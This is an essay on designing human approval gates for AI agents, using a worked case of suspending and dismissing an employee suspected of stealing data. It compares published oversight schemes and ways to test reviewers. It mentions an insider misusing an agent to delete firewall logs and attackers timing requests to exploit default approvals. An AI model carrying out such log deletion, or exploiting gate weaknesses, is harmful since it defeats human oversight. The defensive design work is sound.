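Every gate needs a rule for silence. Suppose the agent's proposed action has a chance *q* of being right. Going ahead with a wrong action costs *M*, and leaving a right one undone until somebody responds costs *D*. Acting on silence does less harm on average when

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*M*, or *q* > *M* / (*M* + *D*)

Here are four actions that an agent might propose when it suspects an employee of stealing customer data, with invented costs for one night's silence:

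| Action | Cost if wrong (*M*) | Cost of not acting (*D*) | Act on silence if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend his access | $300 | $50,000 | 0.6% |
| Dismiss him | $40,000 | $200 | 99.5% |
| Delete his mailbox | $20,000 | $1 | 99.995% |
| Send his final pay | $300 | $500 | 38% |

If the reviewer doesn't respond, the agent should go ahead with the suspension and the final pay, but not with the dismissal or the deletion. The thresholds for dismissal and deletion are so high that no realistic alert would reach them, and an automatic dismissal would be unfair anyway.

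Published advice mostly favours blocking an action when a check on it can't be completed. The current version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. AWS says the fallback is typically to block the operation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for confidential data in what programmers send to coding agents. The filter blocks a message if its classifier takes more than ten seconds because, according to the paper, a leak is permanent while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

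That reasoning is sound when doing nothing is safe, but not for the laptop that is trying passwords at three in the morning. A company can follow IMDA's advice and still isolate the laptop at once if it approves the isolation in advance through a standing rule and has an analyst confirm or reverse it afterwards.

Attackers can wait for a public holiday if the system approves unanswered requests by default, or bury an urgent request under 300 others if it rejects them. The company should therefore limit what the system can approve without an answer, for example to one account at a time, and pass an unanswered request to a second person well before the deadline.

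Software can also mistake silence for a decision by accident. *The Last Human Gate* warns that a timeout, a missing source or a malformed record must lead to a failure state that the company has specified, never to a default approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a program that is shutting down answers an open request with "cancel" and the agent reads this as a person's refusal. The agent should be told that nobody answered. Otherwise it may drop a task that its user still wants, and the company's records will wrongly show that a reviewer refused.

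Four of the five harnesses that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* tested wait indefinitely for an answer. This does little harm when a programmer has gone to lunch, but it is dangerous when a request has a deadline. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) instead gives each approval task a deadline, after which a default from the company's policy applies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says that software should never answer a request on a person's behalf. A company can satisfy both by letting the request expire and recording that a standing rule made the decision.

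The workflow also needs a rule for late answers. If the agent recalculates a payment on Friday and a payroll officer approves the old amount on Monday, the software should reject her approval and show her the new amount. Giving each request its own number helps, because if the software tracks only "the current request", her click could approve something she has never seen.

### Dismissing an employee suspected of stealing data

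A security agent finds that a salesman's account is copying customer records to a private online drive and has already copied 9,000. The agent can also use the HR system, and the company's checklist for departures includes dismissal, final pay and deletion of the mailbox. If the company required one approval for the whole checklist, the copying would continue while a manager considered the dismissal. If it let the agent run the whole checklist without approval, the salesman could lose his job before anyone had spoken to him.

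**Suspending the salesman's access** can't wait. It is right whether he is stealing the records or a thief has his password, so the agent needs much less evidence than a dismissal would require. The agent ends his sessions and disables his account, and a security analyst and an HR manager review this the same evening. He stays on full pay and gets a phone number to call, since he can no longer send email. If the suspension was a mistake, he would lose an evening's work and suffer some embarrassment. A suspension lasting weeks would be hard to distinguish from a punishment, so the HR manager must renew or end it by Monday.

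If nobody reviews the suspension that evening, his access stays off and the request goes to the next manager. An automatic expiry would be a bad idea here, because it could let a thief back in at midnight.

**The dismissal** depends on who was at the keyboard, which the alert doesn't show. The HR manager sends the employee the evidence and asks for his explanation. He might say he was in a meeting at 4:40, and the door records might confirm it. A senior manager then decides. If she doesn't answer, he remains employed and the company pays another day's wages.

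**The mailbox** may contain a message that clears him, such as one that tricked him into giving away his password. Deleting the mailbox has no deadline, so the request can wait until the legal department is sure that nobody will need it. The agent should save a copy on Thursday, locked so that nobody can read it without a separate approval, because the mailbox also contains other people's private messages. The company also has to check that closing his account doesn't start an automatic deletion some weeks later, which would erase the mailbox without approval even if the approval form treats an unanswered request as a refusal.

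The server logs need the same protection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A salesman who was stealing records could try the same thing.

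If the company dismisses him, **his final pay** must go out by the payroll run, or earlier where the law requires it. The agent calculates the amount and sends it to the payroll officer for review two days before the deadline. Any dispute will most likely be over deductions, such as $900 for a laptop he hasn't returned. If she doesn't answer in time, the company should pay the wages he has earned and leave out the deductions, which it can pursue later.

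A limit on the total payroll would not replace her check. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, that can act only within an authorisation the HR director issues before each monthly run. The authorisation specifies which records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside it. A tight enough ceiling would stop an extra zero on someone's salary. But if the payroll were $2 million and the ceiling 2% higher, the ceiling would not catch a $900 mistake in one person's final pay.

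| Action | Can somebody undo it? | When does delay do harm? | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and a locked copy of the mailbox | Yes | Within hours, if the logs overwrite themselves | The agent | It has already happened |
| Suspend his access | Yes | Within minutes | The agent, with a review the same evening | Access stays off, and another manager gets the request |
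| Ask for his explanation | No | After a few days | HR manager | Her deputy takes over |
| Dismiss him | Rarely in full | Seldom | Senior manager, after hearing from him | He stays employed and paid |
| Delete the mailbox | No | No deadline | Legal department | The mailbox stays |
| Send his final pay | Only partly, if it is late or too low | At the payroll run | Payroll officer, two days before | Earned wages go out without deductions |

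### Where published schemes disagree

Several organisations have published schemes for deciding which actions need human review. They agree that a person should approve actions that are both serious and irreversible, but differ on how to handle almost all other actions. In the table, the first AWS entry is *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, and the second is the AWS page on critical decisions.

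| Scheme | What it looks at | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, reliability advice | Impact and reversibility | High-risk or irreversible actions; medium-risk ones go ahead with a notification |
| AWS, security advice | The kind of action and live warning signs | Every change to data, with stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages |
| Cheng and Cheng | Risk, uncertainty and company policy | Whatever meets conditions that the company sets |
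| IMDA | Stakes, reversibility, unusual behaviour and the user's own limits | High-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions, and any the user adds |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Impact, likelihood and reversibility | High-impact actions; several agents can approve moderate ones |

Cheng and Cheng's scheme is the most general. It covers when a person should step in, who that person should be, what they should do (approve, correct or only watch) and where the request should reach them. This helps a company design a gate, but the company still has to work out which actions need one.

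AWS gives contradictory advice on small changes to data. Its reliability advice lets an agent carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, while its security advice requires a reviewer for any change, even a low-risk one. At the 33 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues measured, an agent that makes 1,000 small changes a day would need more than nine hours of daily review. The reliability advice is therefore the better starting point for changes that are easy to undo.

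For moderate risks, AWS's reliability advice is to notify a person, while the cyber agencies would have several agents approve the action together. If each of two agents misses 17% of dangerous actions, both miss about 3% of them when their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as 17% when they overlook the same things.

Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, has a person approve its AI agent's fixes for moderate-risk IT requests. According to IMDA, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests alone. For the next 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes.

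Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible and puts them in its safest tier. But a thief who requests a reset could read the employee's email and redirect her salary before the next audit, which takes place every two weeks, and changing the password again would not undo that. The agent asks the user to confirm the fix, but in this case the user is the thief. Dayos may check identities in some other way, but a company that copies its tiers should ask who could be hurt before anyone undoes the action.

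**Permanent permissions.** Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, asks again in each session before it edits files, but users can permanently approve a shell command for a project. AWS's security advice is to allow lasting permissions only if each covers a specific command or resource, and to either exclude riskier operations or make people reconfirm them. Tencent reduces the danger by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed similar ones, but this protection depends on how well its software detects suspicious commands.

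Nearly all of these schemes include impact and reversibility, but AWS, Dayos and the cyber agencies leave harm from delay out of their criteria for sorting actions. Cheng and Cheng consider urgency mainly when they choose between a text message and an email. This is a serious gap for security work. Disabling a powerful account during an attack has a high impact, so a company that followed the criteria literally would wait for approval before doing it. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, in advice that also encourages companies to use AI for cyber security. Under that advice, disconnecting the order server would need approval, but suspending one salesman's account probably wouldn't.

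The cyber agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the agent in the dismissal example shouldn't have access to the HR system. A cautious company could follow this advice and still automate the suspension with an ordinary security tool, leaving every later step to people.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require fresh approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments. The list is easy to remember and makes a good first draft, but it treats an email to one applicant the same as an email to 5,000. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how many approval prompts are too many.

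### Testing a gate

A company can test a gate by sending it a request that should be rejected but would do no harm if approved. For the bank-change gate, a tester can create a fictional employee and request a new account number for her. If the payroll officer approves the request, no money moves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying near misses, which makes the tests resemble mistakes the company's agents make.

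A company can test the approval step before a dismissal by giving a manager an old case with the names and one important fact changed, such as a door record that places the suspect elsewhere, and seeing whether she notices. The test should not use a false accusation against a real employee. The company can test a review that comes after the action in a similar way, by having the agent wrongly suspend a dummy account at 2 a.m. and timing how long an analyst takes to restore it.

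IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are more informative, because if a request takes a minute to read and half the approvals arrive within three seconds, reviewers aren't reading it.

A company should measure waiting time separately for nights and weekends, and look at the slowest answers as well as the average. A three-hour wait is fine for deleting a mailbox but far too long when a server is under attack.

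Before testing a review gate, a company should write down what result would count as failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends stating what a gate is meant to achieve and deciding in advance what observation would show that it works. It found no strong evidence that human gates work in general, which is a good reason for each company to test its own.

A few missed tests aren't enough to show that a gate isn't worth keeping. In the payroll illustration, where the gate broke even at a catch rate of about 12%, the officer would have to miss 25 tests in a row before the company could be 95% confident that the gate costs more than it saves.

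Even then, the company should try to repair the gate first. The reviewer may lack the evidence she needs or have too many requests, or somebody else may know the subject better. People can also improve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51.4% in the second. If a redesigned gate still fails, the company should replace it with something else, such as a spending limit, a delay or a narrower permission. Where the law requires a person, the company must instead keep changing the gate until it works or stop using the agent for that decision.

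An approval gate that has stopped no real fraud all year may still be worth keeping. If the officer catches 18 of 20 test frauds, the most likely explanation is that no one attempted a real one. The gate costs the same whether or not anyone does, and stopping one fraud next year could save enough to cover that cost.

### When to stop asking

Randall Degges described to IT Brew a test for dropping human approval, which is whether a person agrees with nearly all of the AI's logged decisions. This test works well for frequent decisions with small consequences, but it is dangerous where rare disasters are possible, because the log may not contain any.

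Suppose one deletion in 20,000 would destroy the only copy of something worth $5 million. The average loss is $250 per deletion, so a $3 review is worthwhile even if it catches little more than 1% of these disasters. Yet a company that logs 5,000 deletions has a 78% chance of seeing no such case, and its agent could agree with the reviewer on every deletion in the log. The company would have to log about 60,000 deletions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

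If the log of 5,000 actions contained one mistake by the agent, the reviewer's agreement with the agent would be 99.98% if she caught it and 100% if she missed it, so the score is higher when she makes the same mistake as the agent.

High average agreement with human decisions can also hide a bad rule for skipping reviews. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 236,532 records of people reviewing machine translations. Reusing earlier decisions for identical text would have skipped 16.8% of the reviews, and adding a rule for short, low-risk passages raised that to 25.0%. Overall disagreement with the human decisions rose from about 5% to 11%, but disagreement was roughly 63% among the extra reviews skipped by the added rule.

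Those disagreements may not have mattered much. In many of the ones the researchers could classify, a person had smoothed an awkward sentence. A missing "not" in an article about medicine would count the same, so a company should score the severity of each disagreement as well as count them.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that an agent can safely take them alone. That is a reason to consider removing the approval step, but the company should first ask how much damage the worst such action could do. If somebody could easily undo the damage, the approval log is enough evidence. If the action could ruin the company or somebody's life, the company should also have evidence from planted tests of that particular disaster.

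The company can also keep approval for some cases and drop it for the rest. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the cheapest review policy that reaches a target accuracy, then test it on cases they didn't use to choose it. They tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. The policy decided which AI answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

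Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. The amount of review needed depends on how well a system's doubtful answers can be told apart from its good ones, which accuracy doesn't measure. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore test its gates again, even if the new model is equally accurate. A target for average accuracy also counts every mistake equally unless the company adds a limit on severe ones, which the method allows.

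A company that removes an approval gate should be able to restore it easily. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's autonomy and when to reduce it. Before removing the gate, the company can decide what would be reason to restore it, such as one serious mistake, a new model or a new tool, and name the person who will do so.
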